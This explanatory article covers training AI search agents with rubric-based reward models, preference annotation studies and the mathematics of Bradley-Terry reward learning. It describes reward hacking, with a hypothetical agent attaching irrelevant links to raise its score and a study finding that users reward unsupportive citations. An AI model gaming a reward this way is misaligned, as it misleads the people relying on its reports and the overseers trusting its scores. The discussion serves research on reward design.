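# Training AI Search Agents with Reward Models Built from Rubric-Based Preferences

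## Search agents, rubrics and reward models

A search agent is a language model that answers a question in steps, choosing at each step whether to issue a search query or give a final answer. The "deep research" products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are search agents that usually return a long report with citations. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that received higher rewards more likely.

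For a question with a known answer, a few lines of code can compute the reward. An open-ended report has no answer key, so one common method starts with a rubric, a written list of what a good report must do. People or models use the rubric to compare pairs of reports, and developers train a reward model to predict those comparisons. They then train the search agent to raise the reward model's score. The method works only to the extent that the score still reflects report quality as the agent learns to raise it.

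### One run of a search agent

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts search agents with retrieval-augmented generation, an older method in which a system fetches pages once and then writes its answer. A search agent can read the results and search again.

In an invented example, a town council asks a search agent whether to replace the town's 40 diesel buses with electric ones. The run begins with this question and some instructions. The agent first writes a line of reasoning that cost will probably decide the matter. It searches for "electric versus diesel bus lifetime cost" and gets back a list of snippets, one from a transit agency that has made the switch. It opens that page and finds fuel and maintenance spending per mile. It then searches for "electric bus range in freezing weather" and gets mostly manufacturers'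 brochures. Finally, it stops searching and writes an answer that links its claims to their source pages.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, and they write such a run as a sequence of states and actions. The state $s_i$ is all the text so far, starting from the question, $s_0 = x$. At each step the model picks an action $a_i$ and writes its content $\zeta_i$. The possible actions are to think, call a tool, answer, or cite a source inside the answer. After a thought, the new state is the old one with the thought added on the end:

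$$s_{i+1} = s_i \oplus (a_i, \zeta_i)$$

After a tool call, the tool's result $o_i$ goes on the end as well:

$$s_{i+1} = s_i \oplus (a_i, \zeta_i, o_i)$$

A run ends when the model gives its first answer. The bus run has five actions: a thought, a search, a page visit, a second search and the answer. The full record of a run is called a trajectory, and the model that chooses the actions is called the policy.

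States built this way get long because they keep every retrieved page. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep the state short in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Their state consists of a memory of facts, a plan and a draft report, and the model rewrites all three as it reads each page in pieces.

Lambert (2026) describes two peculiarities of training on such runs in the tool-use chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward typically arrives only after the whole trajectory, so all the queries and sentences share a single score. The training update also skips the retrieved text, because the model did not write it. Some developers add a process reward, which scores intermediate steps such as single queries.

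### Why reports need a different reward

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. If the council had asked what year its bus depot opened, a program could compare the agent's answer with the recorded year and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained its agent this way on short factual questions. The reward takes little compute, and the agent cannot get it by making a wrong answer sound persuasive.

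Now consider two answers to the question about replacing the fleet. The first is the broad answer:

> Yes, electric buses cost more to buy but less over a twelve-year life, because fuel and maintenance are cheaper. They also make the air on busy streets cleaner. They are likely to lose about a third of their range in hard frost, and you would need to pay for a bigger grid connection at the depot.

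Its only link goes to a manufacturer's brochure, which covers fuel costs and nothing else. The narrow answer says less:

> Switching probably lowers running costs. Two transit agencies that switched report spending less per mile on fuel and maintenance. I found no reliable figures for winter range or the depot's grid connection, so the lifetime cost is still unclear.

It has two links, one to each agency's accounts, and both pages contain the figures. A councillor listing things to budget for might find the broad answer more useful, but an auditor would reject it. There is no reference text to match either answer against, and a third answer could be better than both while sharing almost no wording with them.

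Training on short questions does not reliably carry over to reports. Shao and colleagues tested several agents trained mainly on short questions on four benchmarks of long answers. Search-R1 averaged 14.9 out of 100 and a similar agent, ASearcher, averaged 10.3, while Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model given a single round of retrieval, averaged 36.5. The comparison is rough because the agents start from different base models and one of the benchmarks gives marks for citations, which these agents do not produce. Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent also trained mainly on short questions, averaged 50.0. So an agent can pick up some report-writing ability during such training, even though a string-match reward does not measure it.

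### Rubrics: fixed dimensions and criteria for one query

The word "rubric" comes from educational assessment. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models as a set of explicit, structured, separable criteria that can be checked independently. They consider a single overall score out of ten a precursor to a rubric, but not quite a rubric itself.

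Rubric items come at two levels of generality. A rubric dimension is a quality that applies to every query, such as factual support, coverage or clarity. A criterion is one checkable item, often written for a single query. For example, "says how far range falls in freezing weather" applies to the bus question and almost no other. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the difference in Bayesian terms, with general principles as a prior over what might matter and the criteria for one query as the posterior after seeing it. Many rubrics use both levels. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, grades every report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, and a model then writes weights and finer criteria for each task.

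Criteria also differ in how specific they are. Shao and colleagues distinguish criteria that state a fact the answer should contain ("should mention benchmarks A and B") from criteria that only name a topic ("should discuss benchmarks"). A passing mention or an invented detail can satisfy a criterion that only names a topic. When a language model wrote criteria from memory, 22% were specific, compared with 56% when it wrote them from search results.

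To turn a rubric into a reward, Shao and colleagues have a language model mark each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and take a weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is the mark on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. (Criteria that describe faults carry negative weights, and the bottom sum leaves those out.) A small rubric for the bus question could look like this, with marks from a careful reader who has opened the links:

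| Criterion | Weight | Broad answer | Narrow answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares costs over the buses' whole life | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Says how far range falls in freezing weather | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Says what the depot's electricity supply will need | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Linked pages support the claims | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted score | | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With a weight of 5 on support, the broad answer scores higher. With a weight of 10, the broad answer scores 0.50 and the narrow answer scores 0.63. The two answers tie at a weight of 7.5. Both rubrics look reasonable, so someone has to choose the weight.

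The last criterion is also hard to check. In DR Tulu, the model that marks the rubric receives the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the linked pages, so it could not tell that the brochure doesn't mention winter range. If it assumed that the link supported the claim, the broad answer would score the maximum of 1 however the criteria were weighted. Shao and colleagues use a separate reward for citations, which compares each claim with the snippet it cites.

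### From preference pairs to a trained agent

In the standard pipeline, developers don't choose weights by hand. They start with preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same query or two actions at the same step, with the better one labeled. A developer runs existing agents on a few thousand questions and keeps two reports for each. Lv and colleagues did this for more than 5,000 questions, filtering out weak reports first because a pair with one obviously bad report provides little information about fine differences.

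Labellers then read both reports and use the rubric to choose between them. If they are told to put factual support first, a labeller who follows the links will choose the narrow answer. The labellers can be people or language models. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a person and under a cent from a strong model. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisy but not very biased, and model labels are the reverse.

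Developers then use the preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores an output or chooses between outputs. Most commonly, they add a small output layer to an existing language model so that it produces a single number, then adjust the model until the preferred report in each pair tends to get the higher number. What the model learns depends on what the preferred reports have in common. The narrow answer has better support than the broad one, but it also has more links and a more cautious tone. A label that records only "narrow is better" doesn't show which of these differences mattered, and training on thousands of other pairs may or may not make that clear.

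The search agent then trains on the reward model's scores. Lv and Shao both use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the agent produces several reports for the same question and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. The score is a proxy reward, meaning it stands in for the quality people want. Suppose the reward model has learned to score reports by their number of links. An agent that attaches six links to every paragraph, whatever the linked pages contain, will score higher but serve the council worse. Raising the proxy reward without raising quality is called reward hacking. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking with rubrics as overfitting to one brittle statement of the criteria.

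Lambert stresses that the agent has still learned in such a case. It has become better at the task the score defines, but that task was never quite the right one. Quality often improves for a while before it falls. Training past that turning point is overoptimisation, which cannot be detected from the proxy reward alone because the reward keeps rising.

The last stage is to check the agent with something other than the score it trained on, such as people reading its reports, a benchmark with different rubrics, or a trial with users. The independence of this check matters a good deal. Lv and colleagues test their agents on DeepResearch Bench, whose official graders are also language models applying written criteria. If the training reward and these graders shared an error, such as a bias toward confident prose, it would go undetected.

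### Three designs

Developers rearrange this pipeline in several ways, and the main difference is where human preferences enter.

In the first design, a reward model trained on preferences scores the agent's output directly, as in the pipeline above. WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 web-browsing model, is an early example. The rubric shapes the labels but doesn't appear in the reward model's output, so a developer who wants to know why the narrow answer scored 2.1 and the broad one 1.4 has only the two numbers. This design is still underdeveloped for research reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as graders of such reports, and none of them was trained specifically for this task.

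A second design uses a judge, meaning a language model prompted to score an output against a rubric, instead of preference training. The judge marks each criterion, and the weighted total is the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used this design for medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On a health benchmark, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that gave one overall rating. DR Tulu also uses this design, with one model writing the criteria and a smaller one marking them. A person can read every criterion and see which ones an answer met. But an answer gets no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out, and no human comparisons are used to correct the weights.

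Lv and colleagues built the third design, in which preferences train the model that writes the rubric. The model takes a query and produces a weighted list of criteria, which a judge applies to two reports that people have already compared. The model receives a reward of +1 if the preferred report scores higher and −1 otherwise. Smaller parts of the reward depend on the rubric's format and a judge's rating of its quality. On the bus question, if the labellers had chosen the narrow answer, the rubric with a weight of 5 on support would receive −1 and the one with a weight of 10 would receive +1. After training, the model writes rubrics for new questions, and a judge uses them to score the search agent's reports. The criteria are still readable and have been shaped by people's choices, but those choices have not been used to correct the judge that applies them.

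*Co-ReAct* (2026), a paper on guiding search agents with rubrics while they run, describes two systems that fall between these. OpenRubrics trains a reward model that takes the rubric as part of its input, and Rubric-ARM alternates between training a rubric writer and training a judge.

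## Annotation studies: how labels are collected and how far people agree

A developer who wants preference labels has to decide who will label, what to show them and what to ask. For the bus question, a labeller could pick the better answer overall or vote separately on support, coverage and clarity. They could also rate each answer out of ten instead of choosing between them, or judge a single search query instead of the finished answer. The labeller could be a trained expert, the councillor who asked the question, or another language model. The developer also picks the pairs, and labellers disagree more on close pairs than on those with an obvious winner.

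### One vote or several

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built an early search agent by training versions of the language model GPT-3 to search and read the web through a text-only browser, mostly on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They then gathered about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Labellers rated how trustworthy each answer's references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and compared the two answers on unsupported information, usefulness and coherence before giving an overall verdict. They were instructed to weigh unsupported information most heavily in that verdict, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core question. Labellers did no research of their own. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

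Nakano and colleagues used only the overall verdict for training. They merged "much better" with "better" and treated a tie as a 50% chance for each answer. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons. That is weak evidence against separate votes, because for most of the project labellers had to fill in the other ratings on only 10% of tasks, and the reward model may have had too few to learn from.

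The overall verdicts were useful on their own. The best version of WebGPT first learned to imitate people using the browser, then wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Labellers preferred these answers 56% of the time over answers written by the people it had imitated, and 69% of the time over the top-voted Reddit answers. The Reddit comparison left out citations to make the two look more alike. Imitation alone would not normally take a model past 50% against the people it imitates, so the reward model had learned something about quality, even though two labellers agreed only 73% of the time.

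If labellers voted on each dimension separately, the developer would still have to choose the weights. With a single overall vote, each labeller decides the weighting, and instructions can shift it considerably. WebGPT's instructions, which put support first, favour the narrow bus answer.

Lv and colleagues gave their labellers a different order of priority. They set no fixed weights, but when the four dimensions favoured different reports, labellers were to put alignment with the question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Factual support counted only as one of several signs of usefulness, though the instructions also warned labellers to check citations and not just count them. The broad answer covers more of the question, so a conscientious labeller could well prefer it. Two labellers could therefore give this pair opposite labels even if both followed their instructions.

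### The Tencent and Fudan dataset

Lv and colleagues, mainly at Tencent and Fudan University, collected labels on 5,651 pairs of research reports in Chinese and English. To create the questions the reports answer, they built a graph of linked entities from web pages, sampled paths through it, and had a language model turn each path into a question, which GPT-5 then reworded. One question asks which cat breed most likely inspired the Cheshire Cat, what colours its coat usually has, and which eye colour goes with each. Because the questions did not come from users, the labellers had to imagine what a person asking them would want.

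Several models then wrote candidate reports. Human reviewers and a model-based checker rejected reports with evident factual errors, muddled citations or facts listed without reasoning, and kept the best two for each question. But an agent may develop the same faults during training that this filter removes. If labellers rarely see reports with invented figures, the reward model has few labels from which to learn that invented figures are bad.

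The labellers were 16 people with at least a master's degree. Lv and colleagues call them experts, which here means careful, educated readers more than specialists, although a labeller could return a pair too far outside their field. Three of them judged each pair independently, and the majority choice became the label. They saw the two reports side by side in random order, with the names of the systems removed. They noted what the question required, read both reports in full, compared them on the four dimensions, and then chose one. The guidelines suggested 10 to 15 minutes a pair, and the researchers flagged any vote that took under three minutes. The form did not allow ties, because labellers in a pilot had used them mostly for borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data. Each labeller also wrote about a sentence giving the main reason for their choice, which the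 researchers used for auditing but not for training.

Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. Lv and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.714 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.428$$

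Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement was 50% in each topic, two experts agreed on about 75% of the law pairs and 67% of the arts pairs. Lv and colleagues attribute the differences to some topics being easier to verify and others more subjective.

These experts were also screened and trained in a way that favoured agreement, so people without that preparation might agree less. Before starting, each expert had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and anyone who later fell below 80% on hidden test pairs had to stop and retrain.

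### Does 71.4% cap a model's accuracy?

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their best rubric writer picks the majority's choice on 65.7% of held-out pairs. If that bound is right, the rubric writer has little room to improve, and most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs, not the model. Whether it is right depends on why the experts disagree.

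One possibility is that everyone agrees on the easy pairs and flips a coin on the hard ones. In 2009, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, worked through this case for linguistic labelling and showed that kappa then estimates the share of easy items. Here 42.8% of pairs would be easy. On the other 57.2% the majority label is itself the result of coin flips, so no model can predict it more than half the time. The best possible accuracy is

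$$0.428 + \frac{0.572}{2} = 0.714$$

which is the bound that Lv and colleagues give.

Another possibility is that one report in every pair really is better, and each expert picks it with the same probability $p$, whatever the pair. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.714$$

which gives $p = 0.827$. A majority of three is right more often than any one of them, because a single mistake gets outvoted:

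$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.921$$

A model that always picked the better report would then match the majority label on 92% of pairs. Experts agree with each other at the same rate in both cases, but the caps on the model's match rate differ by about 20 points.

These two cases are in fact the ends of a range, as long as the experts vote independently. Let $q$ be the probability that a randomly chosen expert picks the more popular report in a pair, and let $t = (2q-1)^2$. Two experts agree on that pair with probability $(1+t)/2$, so 71.4% agreement fixes the average of $t$ at 0.428. The best possible accuracy on the pair's majority label is

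$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3\sqrt{t} - t^{3/2}}{4}$$

This function is concave in $t$, so for a fixed average $t$, the cap is highest (92%) when every pair has the same $t$ and lowest (71%) when every pair has a $t$ of either 0 or 1. If 30% of the pairs were coin flips and the experts erred equally often on all the others, the cap would be about 83%.

| | Coin flips on hard pairs | Equal error on every pair |
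|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71% | 71% |
| Three experts agree | 57% | 57% |
| Ten experts agree | 43% | 15% |
| Best possible accuracy on the majority label | 71% | 92% |
| A further expert's accuracy on the majority label | 71% | 78% |

The share of unanimous pairs can't show which case is closer to the truth. With three votes and two options, every pair is either 3–0 or 2–1, so the rate at which two experts agree determines the rate at which all three do. Labels from ten experts on a few hundred pairs would easily distinguish the cases.

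Which account is right affects how a developer should use the data. If the coin-flip account is right, about a quarter of the unanimous labels are random choices that happened to agree. If the equal-error account is right, fewer than 1% of the unanimous labels mark the worse report as better, and those pairs alone would make very clean training data.

The real dataset probably mixes toss-ups with pairs that experts sometimes mislabel. Lv and colleagues deliberately kept close pairs, and some of those must be toss-ups. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman had found that people reversed some of their own metaphor labels after four to eight weeks, roughly as they would if they were flipping coins. The differences between topics also rule out a single error rate across the dataset, but they are too small to lower the cap much. With equal error within each topic, the cap would be 89% for the arts and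 94% for law. The hidden test pairs are also evidence against pure coin-flipping. An expert who flipped coins on 57% of pairs would match the researchers' labels about 71% of the time and would usually fail the 80% requirement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test pairs came from the practice set and may have been clearer than the rest or already familiar to the experts.

A model can also agree with its labellers more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators who shared one underlying rule, and trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of their labels. Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, while the classifier agreed with them at about 0.35 because it averaged out their noise and applied the rule consistently.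 Its advantage disappeared when the annotators relied heavily on information it didn't have. A rubric writer that scores 65.7% may also lack information the annotators used, in which case better inputs or a better model would help. The simulations show only that agreement between annotators doesn't prevent a model from getting past 71%, not that any particular model will.

All of these caps apply to predicting the majority's choice. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes how often annotators agree with one another, which researchers can observe, from how often they agree with the true label, which researchers usually can't observe. If the experts all favoured confident prose, they would agree more, and a model could predict their votes more accurately without getting better at recognising a good report.

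### Whether users reward citations that support nothing

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks through a public website where people typed in a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for one. The voters had asked the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted, whereas the experts in the Tencent and Fudan study had to infer it. But the voters might share a weakness, since they had no rubric and did not have to open any links.

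Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choices, to estimate which features of an answer were associated with winning. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win. Length had a coefficient of 0.33 and the number of citations 0.21. The effect of length was less than half as large for simple factual questions. Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to lose slightly more often, while those that cited social media tended to win slightly more often. After looking at some of the losing answers, they suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when someone asks about recent events.

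They also checked the citations in about 800 conversations by fetching the cited pages and having a language model decide whether each page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it, or contradicted it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones, so a one-unit increase in the normalised difference multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.34 and 1.31, respectively. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

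Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The votes are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because the analysis is correlational. Answers with many citations may also be more thorough, and users may have preferred them for that reason. A cleaner test would replace the links in a single answer with irrelevant ones and see whether people still chose it. The conclusion is still plausible, because voters would have had to open and read the cited pages to notice many of the irrelevant citations. These linked to pages on a related subject or were attached to claims that differed slightly from what the page said.

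The broad bus answer, with its link to a manufacturer's brochure, is a mild example of this. Training on such votes would do little to make a reward model score a supporting link above an irrelevant one, and irrelevant links are much easier for a search agent to produce. Lv and colleagues warned their labellers about citation counts, but we can't tell from the agreement figures whether anyone followed the links in the time available.

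Miroyan and colleagues also had three experts judge 100 of the pairs, and the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time. Agreement was 73% for WebGPT and 71.4% for the Tencent and Fudan reports, but differences of a few points mean very little because the studies handled ties differently. Miroyan and colleagues left ties out, Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a non-tie as half an agreement, and Lv and colleagues did not allow ties.

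### Labelling one search step at a time

Judging a single search step takes much less reading than judging a report. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers collected labels for individual steps in RAG-Gym, their framework for training search agents. They took 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and 1,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA. An untrained agent attempted each question several times, and the researchers kept only the trajectories that ended in the right answer. At each step of those trajectories, they sampled several possible next actions and had GPT-4o rank them.

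GPT-4o's instructions contained three criteria. Under sufficiency, answering should rank above more searching if the agent already has enough information, and is premature if it does not. Under utility, queries should rank higher if they are precise and relevant to the question, and under non-redundancy, if they would bring in something new. Suppose the bus agent has read one transit agency's page on fuel and maintenance costs. It could now search for electric bus range in freezing weather, search again for the lifetime cost of electric and diesel buses, or write its answer. The range search should rank first, because the cost search nearly repeats an earlier one and the agent does not yet know enough to answer. Each ranking then yields preference pairs.

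The instructions also required GPT-4o to assume that the agent knew only what it had retrieved. This matters because a language model can often answer a HotpotQA question from memory after a useless search. Filtering out runs with wrong answers does not remove such cases, but GPT-4o can still rank the useless search below a better one. The filter also discards runs in which the agent searched well but drew the wrong conclusion. It requires a known answer, so a developer who wanted step labels for open-ended reports would have to do without the filter or find a substitute.

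Xiong and colleagues report 85.8% agreement with human judgement on MedQA, and their results section describes this as the agreement of GPT-4o's annotations. According to their methods section, however, medically trained co-authors labelled some of the MedQA trajectories, and the researchers compared these labels with the choices of a reward model trained on GPT-4o's rankings. The figure therefore depends on both GPT-4o's labelling and how well the reward model learned from it. GPT-4o itself may have agreed with the co-authors more or less often. The researchers give no human baseline alongside the figure, such as the rate at which two of the co-authors agreed with each other.

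The medical steps are short, the criteria are narrow, and the underlying questions have right answers, so the gap between 85.8% and the 71.4% for whole reports doesn't show that a model labels better than people do. Lv and colleagues had also removed the weak reports, whereas Xiong and colleagues sampled actions from an untrained agent, and some of those were probably easy to reject. The comparison suggests that small, well-defined judgements are easier to label consistently. None of these labels measure whether a run made of well-chosen steps ends in a good report.

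### What written criteria cost

Votes also take less work than having experts write criteria for each question. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had people write every criterion for 101 research questions. One person drafted the question and its criteria, a second sent them back with comments until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result independently. No language model wrote a first draft, because people who edit a draft may stay too close to it. The writers had a strong background in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but as in the Tencent and Fudan study, "expert" did not mean a specialist in the topic.

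The work produced 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question and a little over an hour per criterion. At the pace the guidelines suggested, three votes on each of the 5,651 Tencent and Fudan pairs would have taken between 2,800 and 4,200 hours. WebGPT's 21,500 comparisons, at about ten minutes each, come to roughly 3,600 hours. The projects therefore needed similar amounts of labour, but one produced criteria for 101 questions while the others produced votes on thousands of questions. These are rough estimates that leave out training and auditing the labellers. A rubric can also be used to grade any number of new reports on its question, whereas a vote covers only the two reports the labeller read.

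Even with criteria this detailed, people and models do not always give the same marks. Nine annotators marked 303 reports from three commercial search agents, and Sharma and colleagues compared the annotators' marks with those of three language models acting as judges. They measured agreement with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible mark, averages the results, and has a maximum of 1. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76 when a criterion could only be met or not met, but fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partially met" was also an option. Some of this drop is expected, because three options leave more room for disagreement than two. The drop is still relevant to training, since DR Tulu's reward also allows half marks.

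Agreement also depended on how the criteria were written. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by one to four points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points, which the researchers thought was probably because the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis. A criterion such as "says how far range falls in freezing weather" is easy to mark. If a model expands it to cover battery chemistry, cabin heating and route planning, two markers can reasonably disagree about whether the broad bus answer meets it. Sharma and colleagues only tested rewriting criteria that humans had written, so their result does not directly apply to rubrics that a model writes from scratch.

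## The mathematics of learning a score and then maximising it

Labellers choose between reports, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each report. Most developers convert the choices into scores with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The conversion loses some information, and an agent trained to maximise the score also learns to produce whatever the score mistakenly rewards.

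### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a hidden positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge picks A over B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

An item with twice its rival's strength wins two times in three. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so developers write the strength as $p = e^{r}$ and train the network to output $r$. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$, as Lambert does in his derivation, gives

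$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of one half, large negative gaps into probabilities near 0, and large positive gaps into probabilities near 1. If a reward model scores the narrow bus answer 2.1 and the broad one 1.4, the predicted share of labellers who choose the narrow answer is $\sigma(0.7)$, or about 67%.

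The gap between two reports' fitted scores measures how consistently people choose one over the other, which can differ from how much better it is. If 95 labellers in 100 reject a report because of a spelling mistake in its title, the gap is 2.9. If only 60 in 100 reject one because of an invented cost figure, the gap is 0.4, although that error could do the council far more harm.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. With $y_w$ for the winning report and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss on a pair is

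$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

For the gap of 0.7, the loss is 0.40 if the labeller chose the narrow answer and 1.10 if the labeller chose the broad one. One gradient step then changes the network's parameters $\theta$ to

$$\theta + \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla r(y_w) - \nabla r(y_l)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's and $\eta$ is the step size. The last bracket is the direction that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The factor $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that the model had given to the wrong choice, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly and confidently barely moves it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicit mining for hard examples. It has a drawback when labels are noisy. The factor is largest when the model is confident and the label disagrees,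 so a labeller's slip on a clear-cut pair moves the model more than a correct label would.

The loss on a single pair also keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, but it never reaches zero, so a model trained repeatedly on the same few pairs could widen their gaps indefinitely. Lambert says developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

Because the formula contains only the gap between two scores, votes cannot fix the level of the scores. Adding 10 to the scores of both bus answers changes nothing. *Poolwise* (2026) proves the stronger result that adding a different constant for each query leaves the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking within each query unchanged. So a report on the bus question that scores 2.1 is not necessarily better than a report on tax law that scores 1.6. GRPO is unaffected because it subtracts the average score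 of the reports on the same query, which cancels the constant. But if a developer withheld every report scoring below 2, the arbitrary constant would affect which reports were withheld.

Comparisons also have to connect the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition that, for a fixed set of items, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. Research-report datasets fall far short of this because most queries supply one pair with one label. The reward model can still learn scores because it uses the same parameters for every query. What it learns about links from the bus question also changes how it scores the tax report, whether or not links mean the same thing there.

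### Weighted sums and gates

A developer can instead train or prompt a model to score each rubric dimension separately and then combine the results. Suppose the two bus answers receive these scores, with A the broad answer and B the narrow one:

| | Support | Coverage | Clarity | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Equal weights | Gate on support at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (broad) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.83 | Rejected |
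| B (narrow) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.77 | Passes |

The weighted sum $S(y)$ works as it did for rubric criteria, and which answer scores higher again depends on the weights. Neither margin is large, and applying the logistic function to them gives predictions that 54% and 48% of labellers would choose B.

In a weighted sum, a report's strength in one dimension can make up for its weakness in another. With the first set of weights, an extra 1.67 points of coverage offset the loss of one point of support. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that rubric scores normally assume that criteria contribute independently and linearly. This assumption suits factual support poorly, because wide coverage is worth little if the claims are false.

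A gate removes this trade:

$$G(y) = \begin{cases} S(y) & \text{if } s_{\text{support}}(y) \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A fails the gate whatever its coverage. SearchLLM, a model behind a live search product, trains with a similar gate. Reports with support of 0.2 and 0.45 earn the same reward, so the agent gets no credit for partial progress towards the threshold. If every report in a GRPO group fails the gate, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from that query. Once a report is over the threshold, only the ordinary weight on support rewards the agent for increasing support further.

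A gate also needs a score with a fixed level, so that 0.5 means roughly the same thing for every query, and pairwise votes can't supply one. A developer could train the support score on ratings of single reports, because *Poolwise* shows that a loss on ratings does penalise shifts in level. The developer could instead check each claim against its source and use the fraction that pass as the score.

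### What an overall vote leaves open

Suppose a reward model starts with equal weights on the three dimensions and a labeller prefers answer B to answer A. For a weighted sum, a gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the answers on that dimension, B minus A, which here is (1.0, −1.1, −0.1). With a step size of 0.1, the weights move from 0.333 each to 0.385 for support, 0.277 for coverage and 0.328 for clarity, and the model now ranks B first. The weight on clarity fell because A happened to be slightly clearer, although the labeller had no complaint about clarity.

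Even a labeller who never made mistakes would reveal only that

$$w_{\text{support}} > 1.1\,w_{\text{coverage}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{clarity}}$$

This holds for 43% of the ways to divide a total weight of 1 among three dimensions, including (0.2, 0.05, 0.75), under which support hardly matters. The vote is also compatible with a gate. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can work out a preference from marks on each criterion, but not the marks from the preference.

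More comparisons help if someone has already scored the dimensions and the pairs vary enough. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives a required number of comparisons that grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and to the inverse square of the tolerated error in the direction of the weights, so halving the error takes four times as many. It takes many more if well-supported reports in the dataset nearly always have more links too, because only the few exceptions show whether people wanted better support or more links.

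When the model has to learn the dimension scores and the weights together from overall votes, more data doesn't settle the matter at all. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) shows that one can mix the learned dimensions in any reversible way, undo the mixing in the weights, and get the same fit. Take $0.5 \times \text{support} + 0.3 \times \text{coverage}$. Define a new dimension $u = \text{support} + \text{coverage}$, and the same total becomes

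$$0.5\,u - 0.2 \times \text{coverage}$$

Every report gets the same score in both versions, but a reader of the second would conclude that people dislike coverage. To get a "support" score that measures support, a developer has to train it on labels about support.

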